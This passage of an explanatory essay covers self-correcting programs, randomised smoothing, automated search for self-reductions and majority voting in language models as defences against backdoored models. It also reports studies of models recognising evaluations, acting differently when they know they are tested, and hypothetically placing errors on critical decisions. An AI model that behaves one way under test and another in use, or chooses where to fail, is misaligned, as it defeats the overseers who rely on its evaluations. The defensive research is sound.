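Suppose the supplier delivers a model that always returns 0. It is accurate enough for either polynomial, and its outputs are the same in both cases, so no procedure that only queries it can determine whether the right answer at the centre is 0 or 1. The error must therefore grow by a factor of at least order *n*^(*d*/4). According to Goldwasser and colleagues, a longer argument extends this conclusion to procedures that also use random labelled examples.

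This limit applies to recovering the true value at *x*. The definition of a secure mitigator requires less, but the polynomial mitigator meets this stronger requirement. The upper and lower limits are far apart. For *n* = 100 and *d* = 8, the example shows that errors must grow by a factor of about 10,000, while the proof allows a factor of about 5 × 10^45.

### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

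Few tasks with real-valued inputs follow a low-degree polynomial closely enough for these methods to work. For image classifiers, the usual alternative is randomised smoothing, which needs no formula for the true answers. To classify an image *x*, the user makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and returns the class the model gives most often.

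Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that researchers now use. Suppose the model gives the most common class with probability at least *p* under this noise, where *p* is above 1/2. Then the smoothed classifier returns the same class for every image closer to *x* than

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A normally distributed quantity has probability *p* of being less than Φ⁻¹(*p*) standard deviations above its mean. If σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33 and *R* is 1.16. A change of size 1 can turn one black pixel white, or change 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels out of 255.

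In the proof, an adversary moves the image by a distance *s*, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all models that give the class with probability *p* at the original image, the one whose probability falls the most has a flat boundary between classes, perpendicular to the move. Its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *s*/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹, and this stays above 1/2 as long as *s* is less than *R*. Every other model does at least as well, so the theorem needs no assumptions about the network. Cohen and colleagues also proved that *R* can't be improved if *p* is all we know about the model.

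The user has to estimate *p* from samples. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same class, the user can state with 99.9% confidence that *p* is at least 0.9993. The radius can therefore be at most about 3.2σ with that many samples. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) compares recent methods on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table adds the 2019 results of Cohen and colleagues, who chose the best noise level for each radius. All figures are percentages.

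| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | – | 49 | 37 | – | 19 |
| Denoised smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Denoised smoothing, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale smoothing | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The 2023 version of denoised smoothing, by Carlini and colleagues, uses an image-generation model to remove the added noise before classifying the image. With σ = 0.5 it certifies nothing at radius 2.0, because the largest radius it can certify is 3.2σ, or 1.6. The multiscale and dual methods choose a noise level for each image. Sun and colleagues proved that this is valid as long as the chosen level is the same for all inputs around the image, and they use a separate smoothed model to certify that it is.

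Accuracy falls sharply even at small radii. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that BEiT-large, the type of classifier behind the denoised results, has an ordinary ImageNet accuracy of 88.6%. The best figures in the table are 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1. Accuracy is much higher on simpler images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) raised certified accuracy at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0% by training the classifier to handle the denoiser's errors, which reduce accuracy more at larger radii.

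The certificates also take a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 noisy copies of each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that avoids most of this computation and achieves higher certified accuracy. But the method replaces part of the network with a linear approximation around each image, so its certificates are only as reliable as that approximation.

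### Corrupting a whole neighbourhood

Certified accuracy covers the worst case over small changes to each image, but it is still an average over images. The guarantee is useful against one of Eve's schemes. If filings were lists of real numbers and the smoothed model had 90% certified accuracy at some radius, no secret change smaller than that radius could alter its answer on the certified 90% of filings.

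The guarantee does not help with a filing that Eve has singled out, because she can corrupt the answers throughout its neighbourhood without noticeably changing the model's score. A user who smooths the model there will see nearly every noisy copy get the class Eve wants, and will calculate a large certified radius. The certificate is valid because it guarantees only that the answer is stable, even though Eve chose that answer. Goldwasser and colleagues add that an attacker can do the same without supplying the model, by tampering with an honest developer's training data.

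The linear mitigator withstands this attack because its queries are spread over the whole region. Suppose Eve targets the centre of the unit ball in 100 dimensions and corrupts every point within 0.9 of it. These points make up 0.9^100 of the ball's volume, so the model's error rate rises by less than 0.003 percentage points. Any defence that samples only within 0.9 of the centre receives nothing but corrupted answers. The mitigator's two queries are each uniform over the full ball, so only about one round in 19,000 queries a corrupted point.

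To use answers from so far away, the mitigator must know how they determine the answer at the centre. Linear functions and polynomials have a known rule for this, but nobody knows a rule that derives the class of a photograph from the classes of random images. Smoothing relies only on the assumption that images close to *x* usually belong to the same class as *x*, so it can query only those images, which are the ones Eve can easily corrupt.

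## Whether reductions can be found automatically

Tasks that seem to have no random self-reduction, such as classifying photographs, might have one that nobody has noticed. Experts found the known reductions by hand, and Erata and colleagues cite a remark from 2000 that finding them "has always been a 'black art'". At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, they presented Bitween, a program that searches for reductions automatically. If a defender could run such a search on any task, the short list of known reductions would matter much less.

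### Learning a reduction without learning the function

In the theory behind Bitween, a learner receives inputs and the values of the target function *f* on them, and must output query functions and a recovery function from classes fixed in advance. The samples are correlated, meaning that each input is uniformly distributed on its own but may depend on the others. The learner can therefore get *f* at *x*, *r* and *x* + *r* for the same *x* and *r*, which independent random examples almost never include.

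Learning a reduction can take much less data than learning the function. For example, a linear function on strings of *n* bits computes the parity of the bits at some fixed set of positions. Every such function satisfies *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*), so a learner can output this reduction without seeing any examples. To learn *f* itself, the learner needs at least *n* examples, even if it chooses the inputs. With fewer than *n*, at least two linear functions fit the data, and any two of them disagree on exactly half of all inputs.

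Conversely, Erata and colleagues prove that anyone who can learn the function from uniform examples can also find a reduction from a comparable number of examples. The learner first builds an approximation of *f*, then tries every combination of query and recovery functions until one fits the approximation perfectly. This search can take exponential time.

Both results assume that the function has a reduction in the chosen classes and that inputs are uniformly distributed. They concern how many examples are needed to find the reduction, and give no reason to think that a particular task has one.

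A learned reduction may also fall short of a worst-case guarantee, because the definition of learning allows an approximate reduction, which may fail on a small fraction of the inputs *x*. An adversary can choose one of those inputs. A guarantee for every input still requires a proof that the identity holds everywhere.

### From samples to an identity

Given a program *P*, the basic version of Bitween works as follows:

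1. It takes a fixed list of queries: *x* + *r*, *x* − *r*, *x* · *r*, *x* and *r*.
2. It draws 30 random pairs of *x* and *r*, usually between −10 and 10, and runs *P* on the queries.
3. It multiplies the outputs together to form monomials, such as *P*(*x* + *r*)*P*(*r*), up to degree 2 or 3.
4. It uses linear regression to express one term as a weighted sum of the others, and repeatedly drops terms that contribute little.
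5. It rounds each weight to a nearby fraction, with a denominator of at most 20 by default.
6. It tests the result on samples it has set aside, then uses the algebra package SymPy to check whether the difference between the two sides simplifies to zero.

Linear regression is enough because an identity that is nonlinear in the outputs can still be linear in their products. But regression can easily find accidental patterns when there are more unknown weights than samples. Five outputs have 56 products of degree at most 3, counting the constant, and Bitween fits them to only 24 samples after setting aside a fifth of the data. The last step is essential because a perfect fit to those samples doesn't show that the identity is true.

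An early success was the sigmoid, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In a 2024 version of the paper, Bitween found this identity from 15 samples:

σ(*x*) = σ(*x* + *r*)(σ(*r*) − 1) / (2σ(*x* + *r*)σ(*r*) − σ(*x* + *r*) − σ(*r*)).

Erata and colleagues believe this formula is the first known random self-reduction for the sigmoid. It follows from the familiar rule e^(*x*+*r*) = e^*x*e^*r*. If σ(*x*) is a probability, the corresponding odds are σ(*x*)/(1 − σ(*x*)), which equals e^*x*. The odds at *x* are therefore the odds at *x* + *r* divided by the odds at *r*. For example, if σ(*x* + *r*) is 6/7 and σ(*r*) is 2/3, the odds are 6 and 2, so the odds at *x* are 3 and σ(*x*) is 3/4, as the formula also gives.

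The identity is easy to check at *x* = 0, where both queries are *r*. Writing *s* for σ(*r*), the right-hand side is

*s*(*s* − 1) / (2*s*² − 2*s*) = 1/2,

and σ(0) is indeed 1/2. The calculation never uses the formula for the sigmoid, however. It gives 1/2 for any function in place of σ, as long as *s* is not 0 or 1, so a function that satisfies this identity must equal 1/2 at zero.

A corrector based on the identity has the usual difficulties with real-valued inputs. If *r* is uniform between −10 and 10 and *x* is 5, a quarter of the queries *x* + *r* are above 10, outside the range on which the program was tested. Small errors can also become much larger. For *x* = 1 and *r* = 8, raising the program's output for σ(*r*) by 0.0001 changes the result from 0.731 to 0.656.

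### Results on 80 functions

Erata and colleagues assembled RSR-Bench to test Bitween on 80 mathematical functions, including powers, exponentials, trigonometric functions and several functions used in machine learning. They compared the basic version of Bitween with an "agentic" one, in which a language model proposes the queries and can call tools to fit and check identities. When a check fails, the tool returns the terms that did not cancel, and the model can sometimes complete the identity by subtracting them.

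| Method | Functions with a reduction | Identities that passed SymPy's check | Identities that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed queries, linear regression | 43 of 80 | 87 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 without the tools | 51 of 80 | 539 | 172 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with the tools | 64 of 80 | 1,628 | 26 |

Many of the new identities were found because the model could choose its own queries. For e^(*x*²), it found that *f*(*x*)*f*(*y*) = *f*(√(*x*² + *y*²)), which it could not have found with the fixed list of queries. The tools did not help every model. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, covered 62% of the functions without them and 59% with them. All the language models compared date from 2025, and current ones would probably find more identities.

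About 24% of the identities that Claude Opus 4.1 proposed without the tools failed the check, compared with less than 2% when it could use them. The researchers then reviewed the 1,628 identities that passed and kept 793. They discarded the rest as trivial, redundant or not self-reductions, and say that they may have missed some.

The check can also reject true identities. Without the tools, Claude Opus 4.1 proposed 12 identities for the natural logarithm and none passed, probably because SymPy does not apply rules such as log(*xy*) = log *x* + log *y* unless the user states that *x* and *y* are positive.

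The agentic version with Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing for 16 functions:

- the inverse functions arcsin, arccos, arcsinh, arccosh and arctanh
- the base-2 logarithm, log(1 + *x*), and the logit, which is the inverse of the sigmoid
- leaky ReLU, Swish and GELU, which are activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions that a network's units apply)
- e^*x*/*x*, sin(*x*)/*x*, *x*^*x*, sin(e^*x*) and one loss function

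Some of these are plainly failures of the search. The base-2 logarithm obeys the same product rule as the natural logarithm, for which the system found 26 identities. Other methods in the comparison found at least one identity for eight of the 16. Erata and colleagues say that a failed search does not show that no reduction exists.

The figure of 64 is also generous, because some of the identities behind it do not meet the paper's own definition of a random self-reduction. For the logarithm of the cosine, the only identity listed restates the formula for the function at two points. For the error function, a standard function in statistics, the identities establish only that *f*(−*x*) = −*f*(*x*), and the query −*x* is not random. One of the identities for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is *f*(max(*x*, *y*)) = max(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)), which does not determine *f*(*x*) when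 *f*(*y*) is larger. The identity for e^(*x*²) does not meet the requirement that each query be uniformly distributed, because the query √(*x*² + *y*²) is never smaller than the absolute value of *x*.

The researchers also tried 17 functions of matrices, vectors and similar objects, such as the determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix, and the agentic version found identities for all of them. These functions are all polynomials of low degree, so interpolation along a line already gives a reduction for each one.

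### From activation functions to trained networks

Every function in RSR-Bench has a known formula, which SymPy needs to check an identity. Anyone who has the formula can usually compute the function directly. The IRS bought a model because it has no such formula for fraud.

Without a formula, the IRS would have to run Bitween on Eve's model and treat the outputs as true answers. An identity with three terms needs 90 outputs for 30 samples. If the model is 95% accurate and its errors are independent, all 90 are right only about 1% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance is 91%. A few large errors can ruin an ordinary regression, though a method that tolerates outliers might do better.

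The identity must also hold for the target function, but the data used to find it come from the model. If the model satisfied the identity at every input, the corrector would return *M*(*x*), including any wrong answer Eve planted. A good fit to the model's outputs cannot rule this out.

The activation functions in the benchmark might suggest that networks built from them have reductions too. They need not, as a small example shows. (The example and the arguments based on it are inferences from the definitions and from classical theorems, not published results about Bitween.) Take a network with two layers and one sigmoid unit in each:

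*N*(*x*) = σ(σ(*x*)).

If *N* satisfied the sigmoid identity, *N*(0) would be 1/2, but it is σ(0.5), or about 0.62. The identity fails because adding *r* to the network's input adds *r* to the first unit's input but changes the second unit's input by σ(*x* + *r*) − σ(*x*), which depends on *x*.

No other polynomial identity of this type works for *N* either. Karl Weierstrass determined which functions have an algebraic addition theorem, a polynomial relation between *f*(*u*), *f*(*v*) and *f*(*u* + *v*) that holds for all *u* and *v*. *On a theorem concerning the elliptic functions* (Phragmen, 2012) gives a proof that first appeared in 1884. Part of the proof shows that such a function behaves like an algebraic function in every bounded region of the complex plane, so its only singularities there are poles and branch points. *N* has a singularity at *x* = *i*π that is neither. The inner sigmoid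 grows without limit near that point, which makes the outer sigmoid swing between very different values at points arbitrarily close to it. So *N* has no algebraic addition theorem of any degree.

A recovery function doesn't have to be a polynomial, though, and *N* does have a non-polynomial identity. Someone who knows how *N* is built can undo the outer sigmoid by applying the logit to *N*'s outputs, use the sigmoid identity on the inner values, and then apply the outer sigmoid again. This works because each layer of *N* has only one unit. An ordinary layer has many units, and the next layer receives weighted sums of their outputs, from which the separate values usually can't be recovered.

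Two units in one layer are enough to rule out a polynomial identity, as in σ(*x*) + σ(√2*x*). According to *Algebraic Addition Theorems* (2012), a function whose only singularities in the complex plane are poles can have an algebraic addition theorem only if it is periodic or a ratio of polynomials. Both sigmoids are periodic in the complex plane, but their periods have no common multiple, so the sum is not periodic. It is not a ratio of polynomials either.

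Real networks store their weights with a limited number of digits. If the second weight is 1.414 instead of √2, the periods have a common multiple and a polynomial relation exists. The sum is then a degree-1,207 ratio of polynomials in e^(*x*/500). The relation between its values at *x*, *r* and *x* + *r* could have a degree as high as 1,207², or about 1.5 million, but Bitween searches only up to degree 3.

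A corrector needs an identity that the target function satisfies. Sigmoids and ReLUs satisfy identities, but that is no evidence that the tasks people train networks for have one.

### Relations between answers when nobody has a formula

Software testers have long looked for relations of this sort, because they often have no correct outputs to compare with. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they check relations between a program's outputs on related inputs, called metamorphic relations. A random self-reduction is an especially demanding metamorphic relation, because its queries must be uniformly distributed and their answers must determine the answer at *x*.

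In the survey's language example, replacing a word with a suitable synonym should not change whether a classifier labels a sentence positive or negative. If the label changes, the tester has found an error. The relation is much less useful for correcting errors, because Eve could corrupt both sentences, just as she could corrupt all the images near a chosen photograph.

Automated search for relations predates Bitween. *MR-Coupler* (2026) cites earlier work on inferring polynomial and other numerical relations, though not self-reductions. Proposing a relation is easier than knowing whether it is true. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out that testers usually guess, mine or crowd-source relations, so the relations' validity is uncertain. The paper treats optimisation as a rare exception because the field's mathematics supplies relations with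 proofs.

A false relation does more damage in a corrector than in a test, where it causes a false alarm that the tester can investigate. A corrector may return the same wrong answer in nearly every round, so a majority vote does not help.

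## Language models: inputs without a uniform distribution and errors that repeat

Many users of language models ask the same question several times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. The replies vary because the model picks each token at random from a range of likely ones, and the vote discards the stray replies. Like a self-corrector, this method uses repetition and a majority vote, but it lacks the random queries on which the worst-case guarantee depends.

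### Turning a prompt into a random question

The corrector for multiplication modulo a prime adds a random number to the input, and one can do the same to a prompt. Suppose a model's vocabulary has 100,000 numbered tokens and a question is 50 tokens long. Adding a separate random number to each token's number, modulo 100,000, gives a string that is uniform over all 10^250 strings of that length, whatever the question was. But nearly all of these strings are gibberish, so ordinary benchmarks don't test models on them, and they have no right answers that could be used to work out the answer to the original question.

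A user could instead replace the question with one drawn at random from a benchmark. The model's score would then apply to the query, but the answer to a random chemistry question doesn't help with a question about tax law. For open-ended prompts, nobody knows how to find queries that both look like test items and have answers that determine the original answer, though it is easy to find queries with either property alone.

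It is also unclear what distribution the queries should have. People's prompts change with the season and the product, and much of an agent's input comes from files, web pages and the output of its own tools. Even if a reduction's queries looked like real prompts, a benchmark score would not apply to them unless the benchmark's questions were drawn from the same population.

### Asking the same question again

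A program that always gets *x* = 20 wrong does no harm to the multiplication corrector, because the corrector runs the program on two random numbers instead. Repeated sampling gives a language model the same input every time, so the same error can recur. Suppose 60% of a model's replies to some prompt give the same wrong answer and the other 40% are right. A single reply is wrong 60% of the time, but a majority vote over 101 replies is wrong about 98% of the time.

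Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, in general, the vote converges to the model's most common answer to a prompt as the number of samples grows. Accuracy on a benchmark therefore converges to the share of questions on which the most common answer is right. Voting can still help a great deal, because wrong answers often differ from one another, so the right answer can win without a majority. In their data on competition mathematics, more than half of the replies were right on only 20% of the problems, yet the vote was right on 45%.

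Bay and Yearick also compared five separate sessions with the same model and found that its success rate on a given problem hardly changed between them. Once the prompt is fixed, the replies behave like independent draws. The vote fails because the prompt makes one wrong answer the most likely, so drawing more replies makes that answer more likely to win.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. A vote over 64 replies was less likely to be right than a single reply on 56.6% of the questions for one small model and 65.7% for another. Average accuracy still rose slightly, because a few questions gained a lot. On the questions where the replies agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for the first model and 28.6% for the second, compared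 with 25% for guessing.

Polling different models has a similar weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld distrusted answer keys from a second program because different programs can make the same mistakes.

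| Questions | Replies | Single reply | Vote | Some reply right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 10,000 from Llama-3-8B | 77% | 87% | 100% | Bay and Yearick |
| Competition mathematics | 256 from Llama-3.2-1B | 27% | 45% | 88% | Bay and Yearick |
| GPQA Diamond | 64 from Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | – | Bahuguna |
| GPQA Diamond | 64 from Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | – | Bahuguna |
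| Colombian law | One from each of 15 models | 90.5% (best model) | 84.3% | 98.4% | *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* |

The single models in the first four rows are small and date from 2024. Larger and newer models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes repeat too. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, 2026) asked, for cases where the vote is wrong, how much of the agreement among replies comes from a stable preference for one wrong answer. For each question, they estimated from other runs how often the model gave each wrong answer, then simulated independent votes with those frequencies. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement for GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers. For five open-weight models, including some from 2026, it reproduced nearly all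 the agreement.

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. This helps voting by making errors rarer, but hurts it by making wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models while keeping the weights the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong replies to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on GPQA Diamond, the probability of a match rose from 61% to 74%. But averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of questions on which fewer than half of the replies were right fell from 37% to 14%.

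The two effects roughly cancelled. On the benchmark where Althoubi compared them most directly, a vote over eight replies removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning. Weighting the votes by signs of the model's confidence was not reliably better than a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model.

### Rewording the question

Rewording a question at random comes closer to a self-reduction than repeating it does. It has a query function, which picks the new wording, and a recovery function, which returns the model's answer unchanged. It also relies on a known relation between true answers, since questions with the same meaning have the same answer. A new wording may avoid an error caused by an odd phrase in the original prompt.

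Each query on its own is still not uniformly distributed. Every rewording of a question about a drug's safe dose is still about that dose, so a model that has learned the wrong dose will probably give it each time. A supplier could also plant a backdoor that responds to the drug's name. Randomised smoothing has the same weakness.

Bogdanov and Trevisan's survey bounds the chance that a query goes wrong by *c*ε, which gives a rough measure of the gap. Suppose the question is one of the 198 in GPQA Diamond, and count all its rewordings as one item. A rewording is always about that item, while a random test question is about it one time in 198, so *c*, the ratio of the two probabilities, is 198. A majority vote has a guarantee only if *c*ε is below 1/2. The error rate ε must therefore be below 1/396, which is less than one mistake in the whole set, so the model would already have to answer every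 question correctly.

The experiments are consistent with this. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) used language models to label texts and took a vote over up to ten equivalent prompts. With ten prompts, average agreement rose to 0.95 and the results varied much less, but the paper warns that voting "does not necessarily improve correctness". *Finding the Cracks* (2026) compares a vote over four versions of each question, with ten replies to each version, with a method that looks for the critical tokens in the model's reasoning and corrects them. The vote was clearly less accurate, although both methods used the same number of reworded questions.

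Another idea is to give each attempt its own strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested this on competition mathematics with eight attempts per problem. Changing the prompts moved the expected score by at most about two points, while replacing a 20-billion-parameter model with a 120-billion-parameter one raised it by eight.

Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question is an exact reduction for one part of the prompt. The user puts the four options in a random order, asks the question, and matches the letter the model chooses to the original option. Each of the 24 orders is equally likely, so a tendency to choose option B no longer favours the same answer every time. Such tendencies can be strong. Althoubi describes an experiment by Ding in which the accuracy of a majority vote fell from 50% to 29% when the options changed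 places. But shuffling doesn't change the content of the question, so it doesn't remove errors about the content.

### Tasks with more than one right answer

A recovery function combines several replies, so they must all be values of the same target function. Suppose a task accepts either 7*x* or 8*x* modulo 101 as a right answer, and a program sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, so it is never wrong. For *x* = 20, the right answers are 39 and 59. With the random number 90 from the earlier example, the corrector queries 9 and 90. If the program replies with 7 × 9 = 63 to the first query and 8 × 90 ≡ 13 (modulo 101) to the second, the corrector subtracts and gets 50, which is not a right answer.

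Most requests to language models are more open-ended than this. A good summary or a working program can take many forms, and two long replies rarely match word for word, so a vote can't rely on counting identical replies. The replies must first be grouped by meaning. Another language model often does the grouping, and its errors then affect the result.

A verifier that can check any proposed answer avoids this difficulty, because it doesn't need the replies to agree. Self-proving models use such verifiers, but only for tasks that people can define formally. In the main experiment of *Trust but Verify*, the verifier was an off-the-shelf language model. It accepted 77% of the answers to GPQA Diamond without revision, and 84% of those were right. Its verdicts are useful for deciding which answers to review, but the 84% is again an average, not a guarantee for each answer.

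### Calls that affect one another

A self-corrector can tolerate randomness in the program. If each reply depends only on its own query and on fresh random numbers, the union bound still holds, where ε is the average error rate over both inputs and random numbers. A language model that starts fresh on every call meets this condition.

Many products do not start each query afresh. If a user sends both queries of a round in the same conversation, the model can compute *x* from them. A memory feature that carries notes between conversations or a folder that several agents share has the same effect. An agent that searches the web may find a different page on its second call, and the supplier may have replaced the model since the benchmark was run.

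Some tasks also have side effects. After an agent has booked a flight, a second call is no longer the same task, and a majority vote over 50 calls would mean making 50 bookings. The user could ask for 50 proposed bookings and carry out only the most common one, but this is repeated sampling again.

For questions without side effects, the user can open a new session for each query and switch off tools and memory. This removes much of what makes an agent useful, and it isn't enough if the supplier runs the model on its own servers, because Eve can record the calls even when the model can't. The one-query corrector for the group word problem isn't affected, but a two-query reduction needs two hosts that do not communicate.

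### Prompts that reveal their purpose

Where an exact reduction exists, each query, taken alone, has the same distribution as a test item, which ordinary testing doesn't guarantee. If evaluators and users also use the same format, a single query carries no information about whether it comes from an evaluator or from a user with an important input. A model without memory therefore can't give good answers in the test and bad ones in use.

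Ordinary prompts often do reveal this. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on the Institute's tests of models before release and finds that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), cites the Institute's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one such test. The abstract of the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than the Institute expected.

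*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported far lower rates not long ago, 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model. These figures come from different tests, so they indicate a rise but don't measure its size. A model can also recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness* (IAPS) cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

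A model can suspect a test without behaving differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a more direct measure of the effect on behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to look for cases where test awareness shaped a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema notes that the figure does not show in which direction the choices changed, or by how much.

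In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added a line to the prompt telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single artificial environment, and peralice calls it tentative. Similarly, Hobbhahn reports that removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert misbehaviour.

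Suppose a model is right on 99% of the inputs it classifies as test items, and so scores 99% on a benchmark, but is wrong on every input it classifies as real use. If the task has a two-query reduction, a single round of the corrector is still right at least 98% of the time, even on an input the model would classify as real use. This is because the corrector never sends the model that input, only queries that look like test items, which the model answers with 99% accuracy.

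Rewording a prompt gives no such protection, because the content can still suggest whether the prompt is a test. A request to move money between two named accounts looks like real use however it is worded, and a company made up by an evaluator may still make the prompt look like a test.

### Errors that fall where they do the most damage

UK AISI's Alignment Team expects that, if a major obstacle in its approach can be overcome, theory will usually guarantee success in a 1 − ε share of cases. Standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as random draws from the data. In the team's worst case, a sufficiently advanced model could "strategically control the failures".

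The difference is large even when ε is small. Suppose an AI system makes a million decisions with an error rate of at most 0.1%, and 100 of the decisions are critical. If errors fall at random, the chance that at least one critical decision is wrong is about 10%. A model that chose its errors could get all 100 wrong and every other decision right, with an error rate of only 0.01%, a tenth of the guaranteed maximum.

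Eve's backdoor produces the same pattern, but here no supplier has to plant anything. The model would only have to recognise which cases matter, and the experiments on test awareness suggest that prompts often contain enough information for that. AISI also argues elsewhere that arguments about average behaviour do not give high assurance if an outside attacker can force the model into rare, unsafe states.

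One simple approach the team mentions is to average over many outputs, so that no single response decides the outcome. This would work for the random queries of an exact reduction, but it would fail for repeated replies to the same critical prompt if the model deliberately answered that prompt wrongly each time. With an error rate of 0.1%, one round of a two-query corrector fails at most 0.2% of the time on every input, and the majority of three rounds fails at most about once in 80,000. For all 100 critical decisions together, the chance of any error would be about 0.1%.

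The team is looking at a related idea for human error. In debate, a training method that UK AISI studies, people judge disputed claims and may be systematically wrong about some of them. One could assume that they are wrong on some unknown ε share of questions, rather than that their mistakes are unbiased. The protocol would then check whether an adversary who chose which questions were in that share could reverse the result, and would report uncertainty if so. Self-correctors rely on the same assumption about a program's errors, but they can also recover the right answer by using a known relation between the answers at different inputs. A protocol that only reports uncertainty does not need such a relation.

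### Arithmetic and linear algebra

Some steps inside larger tasks do meet all the conditions. One example is multiplying two matrices modulo a prime. An evaluator can put uniformly random matrices into a fixed prompt and measure how often the model is right. A user can then split their own matrices into random parts, put each pair of parts into the same prompt, and open a new session for each call. Every product has exactly one right value, and every query has the same distribution as a test item.

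Numbers with decimals have the same loss of precision as other real-valued inputs. Whole numbers avoid this problem because the remainders modulo enough different primes determine a whole-number result. The user can correct the calculation modulo each prime, then combine the remainders with a standard formula.

Ordinary software already does this arithmetic exactly and with far less computation than a language model, so an agent that needs a matrix product should call a trusted library. Correction is more useful when the fast routine is untrusted, for example because a language model wrote it or an outside company runs it. If the routine has no access to stored data, a network or a clock, it acts as a fixed function, and Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld designed their correctors for such programs. A corrector would then protect the user from both a rare bug and a deliberate trap in the routine, as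 long as the code that splits the inputs and combines the results is simple enough for people to check.

The steps around the calculation remain uncorrected. In a tax filing, a corrector could fix errors in the sum of the deductions. But there is no known reduction for judging whether each deduction is honest, and a mistake in that judgement makes the tax bill wrong even if the sum is exact.
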